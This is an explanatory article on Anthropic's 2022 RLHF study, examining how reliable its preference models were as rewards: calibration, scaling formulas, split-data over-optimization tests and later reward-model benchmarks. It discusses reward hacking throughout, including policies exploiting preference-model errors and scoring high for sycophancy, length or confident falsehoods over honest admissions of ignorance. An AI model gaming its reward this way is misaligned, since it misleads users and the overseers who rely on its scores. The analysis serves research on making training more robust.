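# What Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless training study found about the reliability of its reward models

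## The study and how it trained its models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, to give answers that people prefer. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In April 2022, the AI company Anthropic published a detailed account of the method, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and tested how far the reward model's scores could substitute for human judgment.

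Developers train a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual explanation that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The drawback is that the language model trains only on an estimate of what people want. In the Anthropic study, which Lambert describes as early and foundational work for Claude, the company's assistant, that estimate rested on about 160,000 choices by a fairly small group of paid workers. Bai and colleagues found the estimate dependable over the ordinary range of answers and less dependable as training pushed the scores higher.

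### From a conversation to a comparison

Anthropic recruited crowdworkers as raters on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for piecework and freelance labor. A rater typed a request into a chat window, such as a question, some text to edit, or a decision to talk over. At each of the assistant's turns, the rater saw two answers, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from there, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

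Anthropic's instructions to its raters include an example in which a user who already has a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. One possible answer gives the address of a website with great advice, but the assistant had no internet access and very often made such addresses up. Another recommends a slow, controlled introduction, a safe place for each animal, and professional help if serious problems arise. Anthropic told raters to distrust the link and praised the careful advice. If a rater compares these two answers and picks the second, the dataset gains one entry containing the conversation so far, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

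Raters also marked how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, on what Lambert describes as an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Anthropic discarded the choices at the weakest setting and treated the rest as better-or-worse judgments of equal weight, however strong the preference. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

In separate sessions, called red-teaming, raters tried to provoke the assistant into harmful or offensive replies and picked the more harmful reply from each pair. Training then counted that reply as the worse of the two. In both kinds of session, Anthropic largely let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

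### What a PM score means

The preference model (PM) is a language model with one additional output. It takes in a conversation and a candidate answer, and at a marker after the last word it produces a single number, the PM score. Anthropic took the design from its earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict ordinary text. It then trained on comparisons that Anthropic had built from public web data, using Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Finally, it trained on the raters' choices. The 2021 experiments had shown that the middle stage helps a model learn more from a small number of human judgments, which are expensive to collect.

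A score means nothing in isolation. Its meaning comes from the difference between two scores, r_A for answer A and r_B for answer B, through this formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives about 88 percent and a gap of 4 about 98 percent. Each additional point multiplies the odds in A's favor by e, roughly 2.7. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so before comparing two PMs, Bai and colleagues subtract each PM's average score on a fixed set of held-out examples from its scores.

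Training uses the same formula. For each pair, the goal is to reduce the loss, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. In the cat-and-dog case, the loss is 0.69 if the PM scores both answers equally, 0.31 if it scores the careful advice one point above the invented link, and 1.31 if it scores the link one point above the advice. Training on many thousands of pairs raises the scores of answers that resemble chosen ones and lowers the scores of answers that resemble rejected ones.

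Bai and colleagues also use Elo scores, the chess rating system that turns wins and losses between players into points on one scale. Here the players are models, and a model wins when a rater chooses its response. A lead of D Elo points predicts a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Setting that equal to the PM formula gives D = (400 / ln 10) × the PM gap, or about 174 Elo points per PM point. A lead of one PM point therefore predicts a 73 percent win rate, and a lead of two (348 Elo points) predicts 88 percent. Anthropic deliberately used both scales, computing Elo scores from raters' choices and using PM scores for the choices the preference model predicted. Because the scales convert into each other, readers can compare the predictions with the actual choices in the same units.

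### Training the policy against the score

The language model in training is called the policy, and the version it starts from is the initial policy. Anthropic made its initial policies from raw language models by a method it calls context distillation. Its researchers had written a long prompt full of exemplary conversations, and they trained models of every size to imitate, without the prompt, how a 52-billion-parameter model wrote with it. The resulting models were already passable assistants before Anthropic used any human feedback.

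Training then repeats a short cycle. The policy receives a conversation that ends with a human message and writes one reply, which the PM scores. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make replies that scored better than expected more probable and replies that scored worse less probable. It clips each adjustment so that a single batch of examples can't move the policy very far. No human sees these replies during the cycle, so the rater who turned down the invented web address influences the policy only through what the PM learned from that choice and others like it. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its comparison data as starting conversations, plus 369,000 that a large language model had written to imitate good human queries.

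The reward has a second term, meant to keep the policy from drifting too far from the initial policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For each reply the trained policy writes, the calculation divides the reply's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the initial policy and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A divergence of one nat means that the trained policy's replies are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the initial policy. Bai and colleagues note that drawing 64 answers from a model and always keeping the one with the highest score corresponds to about 4.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 64.

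The total reward is then:

total reward = PM score − 0.001 × KL divergence

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the standard RLHF objective in this form, with the coefficient left open. Anthropic set the coefficient to 0.001, which is tiny. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty stayed below 0.1 PM points, which is 17 Elo points, or the difference between a 50 percent and a 52.5 percent win rate. A policy that gained one point of PM score could have moved 1,000 nats before the penalty cancelled the gain. Bai and colleagues suspect that the term might be "wholly unnecessary".

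The policy was effectively trained only on the preference model (PM) score. PPO's clipping and a low learning rate slowed changes to the policy but did not alter its objective. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their only reason for using the raw score as the reward was that earlier work had done so. They suggest that penalizing bad answers more heavily might improve the model's worst outputs, but they did not test this.

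### The data and the model sizes

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three tranches, each with better models behind the chat window than the one before.

| Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model ("base" data) | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models ("online" data) | 22,000 | 0 |

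Rejection sampling, also called best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The system samples several answers, usually 16 in this study, scores them with a PM trained on the base data, and shows the rater the highest-scoring one. The base and rejection-sampling data together contain 140,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this the static dataset and use it for most of their experiments. Anthropic collected the online data later, over about five weeks, from RLHF models it retrained roughly once a week.

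In the red-team column, about 95 percent of the comparisons involve answers from the first and least capable assistant, and none involve answers from a model that had gone through RLHF. The PMs therefore learned what makes a good reply to a harmful request almost entirely from the answers of an assistant whose only training on the subject was to imitate a prompt.

Bai and colleagues trained both PMs and policies in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the last. This let them test whether larger PMs give more reliable rewards. Nearly all the comparison data came from models with 52 billion parameters, so the PMs were trained on few answers like those a small policy writes. The results for small policies therefore mix the effect of policy size with the effect of this unfamiliarity.

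### Misspecification, robustness and over-optimization

A reward is misspecified when it differs from what its designers want, so raising it may not improve behavior. Wang and colleagues define a substitute reward as misspecified if it does not rank answers in the same order as the true objective. By that standard, every learned PM is misspecified to some degree. The practical effect depends on how large the error is, which answers it affects, and whether training steers the model toward those answers.

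Bai and colleagues define a fully robust preference model (PM) as one that would agree with people even on dialogues quite different from those in its training data, and they say they do not expect theirs to meet that standard. Over-optimization happens when the policy trains so far against an imperfect PM that it exploits the PM's errors, and its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls.

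A PM can be right on average and still fail in this way. Suppose a PM overrates half of all answers by one point and underrates the other half by one point. Its average error is zero, but overrated answers will be heavily represented among those with the highest scores, which training makes more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistician's point of view, states the general rule that a reward model has to be reliable on the kinds of answers that optimization leads to, and that a good fit to the existing comparisons does not guarantee this. The more a PM overrates some type of answer, the more strongly training pushes the policy toward it.

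Bai and colleagues write that the failures of robustness they observed "can be viewed as an instance of 'reward hacking'", in which a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Some researchers use the term more strictly. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition that requires optimizing the substitute reward to make the true outcome worse, which would exclude a policy whose real quality merely levels off while its score climbs. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers have since studied over-optimization of human-feedback rewards in depth, and the more recent worry is reward hacking on reasoning and coding tasks whose solutions are hard to check. The basic problem is still that the reward only approximates what its designers want.

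### Four sources of mismatch

A PM's score can differ from what Anthropic wanted because the PM predicts the raters badly or because the raters are a poor guide to what is good. Too little data and unfamiliar answers cause bad predictions, which anyone can detect by showing the new answers to raters and counting their choices. Biases the raters share and errors they cannot see are harder to detect, because the reward will be wrong even if the PM predicts the raters perfectly.

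The simplest problem is too little data. A preference model (PM) trained on a limited number of noisy choices will pick up some accidental patterns, which more comparisons of the same kind should remove. The shortage does the most harm where good answers are rare. Bai and colleagues attribute the weakening of their PMs at high scores mainly to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring answers, which an early assistant seldom produced.

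Preference models (PMs) also have difficulty with answers unlike those they trained on, and more data of the old kind does not help. RLHF routinely produces such answers because its purpose is to change what the model writes. The study gives an example with two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One apologizes and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed, but it says the country has 270 electors in all, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The PMs scored the wrong answer far higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer themselves, while the PMs had trained only on answers written by models. This explanation is plausible, but a rater who did not check the figures might also have chosen the wrong answer, in which case the PMs had predicted their raters correctly.

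Raters can also share a bias that leads them to favor the wrong answer. Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues call probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. Lambert lists sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with what they already think) and a preference for long answers among the biases that commonly pass from preference data into finished models. The makeup of the workforce increased this risk. When Anthropic first screened its raters, about 20 people accounted for some 80 percent of the data, and it judged them by their writing, not their choices. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time. Careless or difficult choices would also lower agreement, so that figure does not prove bias, but it does mean that predicting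 the raters' choices was a different task from predicting those of Anthropic's staff. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the comparisons that Anthropic released, reports quality problems and a failure to pin down what harmlessness means, which is perhaps unsurprising because the raters had to supply most of the definition themselves. Splitting the data between two PMs and using one to check the other gives little protection against shared biases, because both PMs learn them.

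Finally, raters miss some errors that they would penalize if they could see them. Asked for the origin of the word "gaol", Anthropic's best model replied that it came from an Old French "gaolie" and a Medieval Latin "gaolium". A professional writer gave "gayole" and "gabiola". Few people could choose between those accounts without a reference book, and Bai and colleagues conclude that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately". The invented web address is a milder problem, because a rater could have clicked on it.

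In Anthropic's 2021 paper, contractors compared assistants of increasing size. The Elo scores rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to raters who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, but the experiment does not rule out that the larger model simply was not much more helpful in short chats. If the researchers were right, the problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer raters can find a better assistant's mistakes.

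## Held-out comparisons: how well the preference models judged good answers

The least compute-intensive check on a preference model (PM) requires no policy training. Researchers withhold some of the raters' comparisons from the training data, then have the PM score both answers in each. The PM's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would get 50 percent. Bai and colleagues normally withheld 5 percent of the static dataset, but for finer measurements they withheld 35 percent, or roughly 49,000 comparisons.

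The large preference models (PMs) got about 72 percent of the helpfulness comparisons right. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn of a conversation and nearly constant after that. Both answers in a pair often came from the same assistant, and many pairs were probably close calls on which two raters would have disagreed, so 72 percent is better than it sounds. A more informative test is whether a PM was right as often as its scores implied.

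### Calibration

The gap between a preference model's scores for two answers implies a probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring one, so it can be tested on enough withheld pairs. If the model is well calibrated, raters should have chosen the higher-scoring answer in about 731 of 1,000 pairs with a one-point gap. Bai and colleagues sorted their withheld pairs by gap and plotted the share the model got right alongside the predicted probabilities.

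PMs trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. PMs trained on a mix of helpfulness and red-team comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the score gap predicted. Bai and colleagues do not explain why, but it may be because a single scale had to cover two kinds of choice and raters were more consistent about one of them. Under-confidence is the safer error for training, because a policy that gains one point will then win slightly more than the predicted 73 percent of comparisons.

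Bai and colleagues conclude from this result that a policy that robustly reaches a given score will win comparisons at a predictable rate, provided that the users resemble the raters, the answers resemble the training data, and the scores lie within the range they tested. RLHF pushes the policy towards unfamiliar answers and higher scores, so running it long enough breaks the last two conditions.

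Calibration also doesn't show whether a PM is useful. A PM that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly calibrated, since it would predict 50 percent for every comparison and be right half the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of many newer reward models and reports that the well-calibrated ones tend to be accurate too, though the correlation is imperfect.

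Some later work uses "calibration" in another sense. *InfAlign* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons is miscalibrated, because its scores for 100 answers to the same prompt do not line up with the answers' ranks. A model can fail that test and still predict raters' choices correctly as often as its scores imply, so the finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's. *WildReward* (2026) uses Anthropic's sense and reports an average gap below 3 percent between predicted and actual accuracy, after fitting a correction on half of the test data. Anthropic's test was harder because it compared raw scores with a fixed curve.

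### Pairs in which both answers score highly

Bai and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and raised it step by step. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. This matters for RLHF because an improving policy writes more and more high-scoring answers, and it can then keep learning only if the PM scores the better ones higher. Bai and colleagues therefore expect diminishing returns from training once a policy's scores are high.

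The paper offers three explanations for the preference model's (PM's) lower accuracy on pairs of high-scoring answers, and one of them involves no fault in the PM. Pairs in which both answers score highly also tend to have similar scores. Two answers drawn from the whole dataset might differ by two points, while two answers near the top might differ by a quarter of a point. A perfectly calibrated PM would be right about 88 percent of the pairs two points apart and 56 percent of the pairs a quarter of a point apart, so its accuracy would drop by 32 percentage points even though its predictions were sound.

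The data contain too few comparisons between very good answers, but collecting more should fix this.

The remaining explanation is that sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart. The PM may be too small to catch subtle flaws, in which case a larger one would do better. But if the raters miss those flaws too, no PM trained on their choices will learn to penalize them, whatever its size.

Anthropic could have tested whether selection explains the decline in accuracy on high-scoring pairs by redrawing the calibration plot for those pairs alone. If raters still chose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time when the gap was one point, selection would explain the whole decline. If they chose it only 60 percent of the time, the PM would be overstating differences among good answers. The calibration plot pools pairs at every score level and the threshold plot ignores score gaps, so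 neither shows the size of the real decline. The same ambiguity affects the finding that a later PM was 74 percent accurate on the earliest comparisons and 67 percent accurate on the newest and best answers.

Later in the paper, when Bai and colleagues argue for collecting new feedback, they write that PMs become "progressively less calibrated and less robust at higher scores", and cite the calibration plot as evidence. That plot shows good calibration, and it can't show what happens at high scores because it sorts pairs by the difference between their scores. A pair scoring 4 and 3 lands in the same place as a pair scoring −2 and −3. The threshold plot does sort pairs by how high their scores are, but it measures accuracy, not calibration. Their claim may still be true, but the better evidence for it comes from the training runs, where a second PM and human raters both rated the policy lower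 than the PM it was training against did.

### What more data and larger models bought

For PMs trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, Bai and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fitted accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the preference model, and D is the number of comparisons it trained on. A preference model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would reach 72 percent accuracy, because both logarithms would be zero.

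Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, and the gains depend on it. With natural logarithms, ten times the parameters adds 1.6 percentage points and ten times the data adds 3.5. With base 10, the gains are 0.7 and 1.5 points. Elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is its natural logarithm, so they probably meant natural logarithms here too. In either base, ten times the data adds about twice as much as ten times the parameters. A PM would need about 140 times the parameters to match the gain from ten times the data.

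Accuracy rises slowly with more data. By a calculation using natural logarithms, a developer who started at 72 percent and added only data would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80 percent. This is a rough estimate because it is far outside the range Anthropic tested. The trends were less consistent on the mixture of helpful and red-team data. On a public set of comparisons between summaries, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues wonder whether this is related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had 6 billion parameters.

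Some of the 28 percent error was probably unavoidable, because people are not consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of 29 where their original preference had been slight. If each person has a settled preference and picks against it at random at some fixed rate, repeating 68 percent of choices implies following that preference about 80 percent of the time. Even a perfect predictor would then match only about 80 percent of their choices. The sample is very small and the task was different (the answers drew on stored memories of the user), but the result suggests that 72 percent is closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks.

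*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an audit of HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, in which a held-out annotator agreed with the others about 3.6 percentage points more often when their combined preference was strong than when it was weak. Anthropic weighted all comparisons equally, so many nearly random choices counted as much as clear judgments.

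### Errors of honesty

Held-out comparisons measure how well the PMs agree with the raters. To test the PMs against another standard, Bai and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had written for its 2021 paper, each with one answer that was more helpful, honest or harmless. The PMs chose that answer 86 percent of the time, far more often than Anthropic's earlier models. Google researchers working on the PaLM language model had reported a mean human score of 75 percent on the same test. Bai and colleagues say only that their PMs were "in a sense" well above the human mean. They are right to be cautious, because Anthropic's researchers decided which answers were correct, so a person could lose points by disagreeing with them.

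The PMs also did well on conversations from another project, Bot Adversarial Dialogues, in which people had labeled a chatbot's replies as harmful or harmless. The PMs gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores, although these replies were probably quite unlike the answers in Anthropic's training data. So the PMs applied some of what they had learned to unfamiliar text.

On three of Anthropic's own comparisons, however, the PMs were wrong by a wide margin. In each, they preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The worst case was the question about American presidential elections, where a reader who knew the subject would have quickly rejected the favored answer. It gave the wrong number of electors, claimed to have searched Google, put the winning total at 250 votes, called that nearly all the electors, and blamed the rule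 for political gridlock.

Three errors are too few to show how often this happens, but they are worrying because if a PM regularly scores a confident falsehood above an honest admission of ignorance, training will teach the policy to stop admitting ignorance. However, RLHF improved the larger models' results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, so the PMs did not reward falsehood in general.

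The raters' preference for dead web links is a similar flaw. Anthropic hadn't expected raters to check facts much. Held-out comparisons can't expose the problem because they count the rater's choice as correct, whatever it was. A preference model that learned to favor dead links would therefore be more accurate on held-out comparisons, the measure Anthropic used most, while becoming a worse reward.

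The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters comes from about 320 pairs in the held-out set, and Bai and colleagues call it poor compared with similar projects. The preference model agreed most with the raters, as expected, since it was trained to predict their choices. The largest preference model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. With 320 pairs, sampling error is about plus or minus five points, so that small difference is weak evidence that the model had averaged out some of the raters' mistakes. The sample may also have been unusually hard, because preference model accuracy was several points lower on it than on the whole held-out set.

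The preference models agreed with Anthropic's researchers on 86 percent of one set of answer pairs but on little more than 63 percent of another. The gap arose because the researchers had written each pair in the first set to contain a better and a worse answer, while the second set paired whatever two answers the assistant had produced. Accuracy on one set is a poor guide to accuracy on another unless the pairs are about equally hard.

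### Later tests of good answers

Researchers have since built harder tests, and the most widely used now ask a reward model to pick one good answer out of four. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 such cases, mostly drawn from unpublished requests by real users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. The gap persists among newer systems. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that one judge model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 90 percent on RewardBench and 76 percent on RewardBench 2.

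Much of that gap may come from the format. To find the best of four answers, a model has to rank it above each of the other three. If a model picks the better of two answers 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it would find the best of four 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or 73 percent. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so this calculation can't show how much of the gap comes from the format, but a lower score on four answers doesn't prove that a reward model judges good answers badly.

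One part of RewardBench 2 tests the problem more directly, using requests with several equally valid answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, where "red" should score about the same as "green". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that leading reward models are good at separating good answers from bad ones but poor at giving equally good answers equal scores. Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward an answer for beating the average of its batch, so when every answer in the batch is good, meaningless differences in score become the training signal.

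Two other benchmarks also found weaknesses in reward models. *RMGAP* (2026) holds correctness fixed and varies only style, and the best of 24 reward models picked the preferred answer in just under 70 percent of pairs. On reasoning tasks, where style has less room to vary, the best ordinary reward model did so in 66 percent. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) looked for answers on which reward models disagree sharply, and found that some models failed to recognize quality in literary writing, complex reasoning or specialized technical material. This evidence comes from five cases, which show that such failures happen but not how often.

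*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive study of whether larger preference models do better. It scaled up the middle stage of Anthropic's training method, which uses public votes, to about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On tests that involved spotting a planted error or an irrelevant answer, loss kept falling with more data at every model size. On tests with known solutions, as in mathematics and coding, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, and the smallest model improved on none of these tests. On tests of open-ended preferences, more data brought no improvement, and sometimes the loss rose.

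Anthropic's raters made choices of the open-ended kind. The study by Wang, Lin and colleagues also includes models that skipped the Stack Exchange stage and trained only on a separate set of 800,000 comparisons. Their accuracy, after a correction for length and formatting, shows what ten times the parameters bought:

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 66.2% | 68.1% |
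| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 62.9% | 60.5% |

The gain of two points on people's choices is close to the 1.6 points that Anthropic's formula predicts with natural logarithms. The match may be a coincidence, since the data and raters were different, but both results suggest that making a model larger helps it only a little in predicting what people like and much more in recognizing correct answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the open-ended tests partly explain the small gain, because people disagree about things like length and the models relied less on style as they grew. Early in the Stack Exchange training, a model was right on 82 percent of the pairs in which voters had favored the longer answer but only 57 percent of those in which they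 had favored the shorter one. Its accuracy on the pairs with shorter favorites then rose slowly with more data.

Cleaner comparisons may help more than model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on clear, verified preferences improved substantially on every benchmark tried. When the training data mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, the models tended to pick up accidental features such as text format. One Skywork model with 8 billion parameters led the table that Malik and colleagues published, scoring 84.1 percent, ahead of several models with about 70 billion. Size still helps when the data are the same, since larger reward models scored higher when Malik and colleagues trained their own under controlled conditions.

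Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 percent on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some with top scores barely improved the policy because they were built on a different language model from the policy's. Anthropic avoided that problem because its preference models and policies came from the same series of models.

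Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that small language models learned best from moderately accurate reward models. They studied a narrow question-answering task and graded the results with other reward models that were themselves only 70 to 78 percent accurate, so this is weak evidence that higher accuracy hurts training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the more convincing objection that RLHF applies a reward model only to answers from the policy in training, and a benchmark of other models' answers may give a misleading estimate of its accuracy on those. In examples of best-of-n sampling from *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), drawing more answers to each question produced new wrong answers that were harder to tell from right ones, and in some cases one of them received the highest score and displaced a correct answer.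 A fixed set of held-out comparisons would have missed those errors.

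## Controlled training runs: checking the reward with a second model and with people

To find the errors in a preference model (PM) that a policy will exploit, researchers have to train a policy on that PM's reward and then judge its answers some other way. People are the best judges available, and Bai and colleagues describe the rigorous test as saving copies of the policy at several points in training and asking crowdworkers to compare them. They did this for their final models, but human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so they also ran a cheaper test that scored the answers with a second PM.

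### Splitting the comparisons in half

The cheaper test checks the reward against withheld data. Bai and colleagues split the static dataset into two halves and trained a separate preference model (PM) on each. The train PM supplied the reward for a policy, and the test PM played no part in the policy's training. Both PMs scored the policy's answers as training went on.

Both scores should rise if the policy is getting better at what raters like, but only the train PM's score should rise if the policy is exploiting an accident in that PM's data. Suppose each half of the data contains 100 pairs in which just one answer opens with "Great question", and raters happened to choose that answer 60 times in the train half and 50 times in the test half. The train PM learns to add about 0.4 points for the phrase, and the test PM learns to add nothing. A policy that starts every answer this way gains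 about 0.4 points from the train PM and none from the test PM.

Before comparing the two PMs, Bai and colleagues subtracted each one's average score on held-out samples, as they usually did. This removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale, so a PM that spreads its scores more widely will still give a good answer a higher number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, corrected for both by setting each reward model's average on the initial policy's answers to zero and then rescaling its scores to fit held-out judgments. The lack of rescaling matters little for two PMs of the same size trained on equal halves of one dataset, but it matters more when Bai and colleagues compare PMs of different sizes.

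The experiment had two sets of runs, each with policies of all seven sizes. In one set, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter train PM. In the other, every policy trained against a train PM of its own size. Test PMs of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which made 49 evaluations per set. The runs with a fixed train PM show the effect of policy size. Comparing policies of the same size across the two sets shows the effect of a larger train PM.

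### Agreement up to about 150,000 samples

In every case, the train PM and test PM gave closely matching scores early in training, but later the test PM gave lower scores than the train PM. In the run that Bai and colleagues describe in most detail, this gap appeared after the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. Until then, the score also rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues conclude that the policy had over-optimized against the train PM, which had become over-confident about the policy, and that RLHF gradually becomes less robust as scores rise.

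Anthropic had 506,000 prompts for RLHF, so a policy that answered each one once would pass 150,000 samples less than a third of the way through. The gap measures only how much the train PM overstates the policy's progress compared with the test PM, so it does not mean that the policy was getting worse. If a policy appears to have gained two and a half points but has really gained two, it is over-optimized but still much improved.

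The 150,000 figure is hard to apply to other training runs, partly because each PM learned from only half the data. According to the formula that Anthropic fitted to its helpfulness comparisons, halving the data lowers a PM's accuracy by about one percentage point, so a PM trained on all of it would probably have stayed reliable a little longer.

The limit on answer length works in the opposite direction. Bai and colleagues capped answers in these runs at 32 tokens (word pieces), against 128 in their other runs. That is about two dozen English words, enough for a sentence or two. A policy under that cap can't raise its score by writing longer answers, and Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls length the easiest surface feature to over-optimize. The cap also left less room for confident invention, such as the long wrong answer about the electoral college. The scores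 might well have diverged sooner if the policies could have written full paragraphs.

### Whether larger preference models are more robust

Bai and colleagues also conclude that larger PMs are more robust than smaller ones. Their main evidence is that policies trained against small PMs eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test PM, and worse than policies trained against the 52-billion-parameter train PM. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the policy stays the same size and only the reward changes.

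The largest test PM's scores may have been biased, though. Anthropic had one language model of each size, so the largest train PM and the largest test PM almost certainly started from the same pretrained model, while the smaller train PMs started from others. If PMs with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes, the largest test PM would overrate policies trained against the largest train PM. Part of the apparent advantage of larger train PMs could then come from this shared origin.

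The small policies were also unstable in training, and Bai and colleagues had to stop some of those runs early. They suspect this happened because the small models' answers were unlike those the PMs had been trained on. The evidence is therefore weakest for small models, where the differences in PM size are greatest.

Bai and colleagues also compared the scores that test PMs gave to policies after 200,000 training samples. Larger test PMs separated strong policies from weak ones by a wider margin. This shows that larger PMs are better at telling policies apart, though they interpret it as a sign of robustness. Training pushes a PM to give large score gaps only where it can predict the raters' choice, so a PM that had learned nothing would score every policy the same. A PM can distinguish weak policies from strong ones and still overrate a policy that was rewarded for exploiting its errors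 over 200,000 samples of training.

The conclusion is probably still right, because Gao and colleagues also reached it in simulations where the same large, fixed model replaced human judgment in every run. In those simulations, policies over-optimized less against larger reward models.

### What two preference models have in common

Bai and colleagues say that these experiments are not conclusive, because the train PM and test PM may fail in the same ways. Elsewhere they are less careful, and write that the test PM does not share the train PM's over-confidence because it was trained on comparisons that neither the policy nor the train PM had seen. This is true only of errors specific to the comparisons in the train half. Both halves came from the same raters, following the same instructions and choosing between answers from the same assistants, and both PMs had the same pretraining. An error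 from any of these shared sources raises both scores equally, so it never appears as a gap between them.

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples, so its results improve on those examples and get worse on held-out data for the same task. In over-optimization, the policy earns more reward on held-out prompts too, so Lambert calls it a problem of measurement, not generalization. He presents Anthropic's experiment as a way to measure over-optimization, but by his definitions the experiment measures only the part that arises when a preference model overfits its half of the comparisons.

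The gap between the train and test PM scores could understate the train PM's error. Gao and colleagues consider a case where a score equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, a rise in the score consists of quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The same reasoning extends to a PM with two kinds of error, one that it shares with another PM and one that is its own. Suppose, for illustration, that quality has a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of 0.4, and each PM's own error a variance of 0.1. When a policy's train PM score rises by 3 points, 2 of them are quality, 0.8 are shared error and 0.2 are the train PM's own error. The test PM has the same shared error, so its score rises by 2.8 points. The two scores differ by 0.2 points, but the train PM overstates the gain in quality by a full point.

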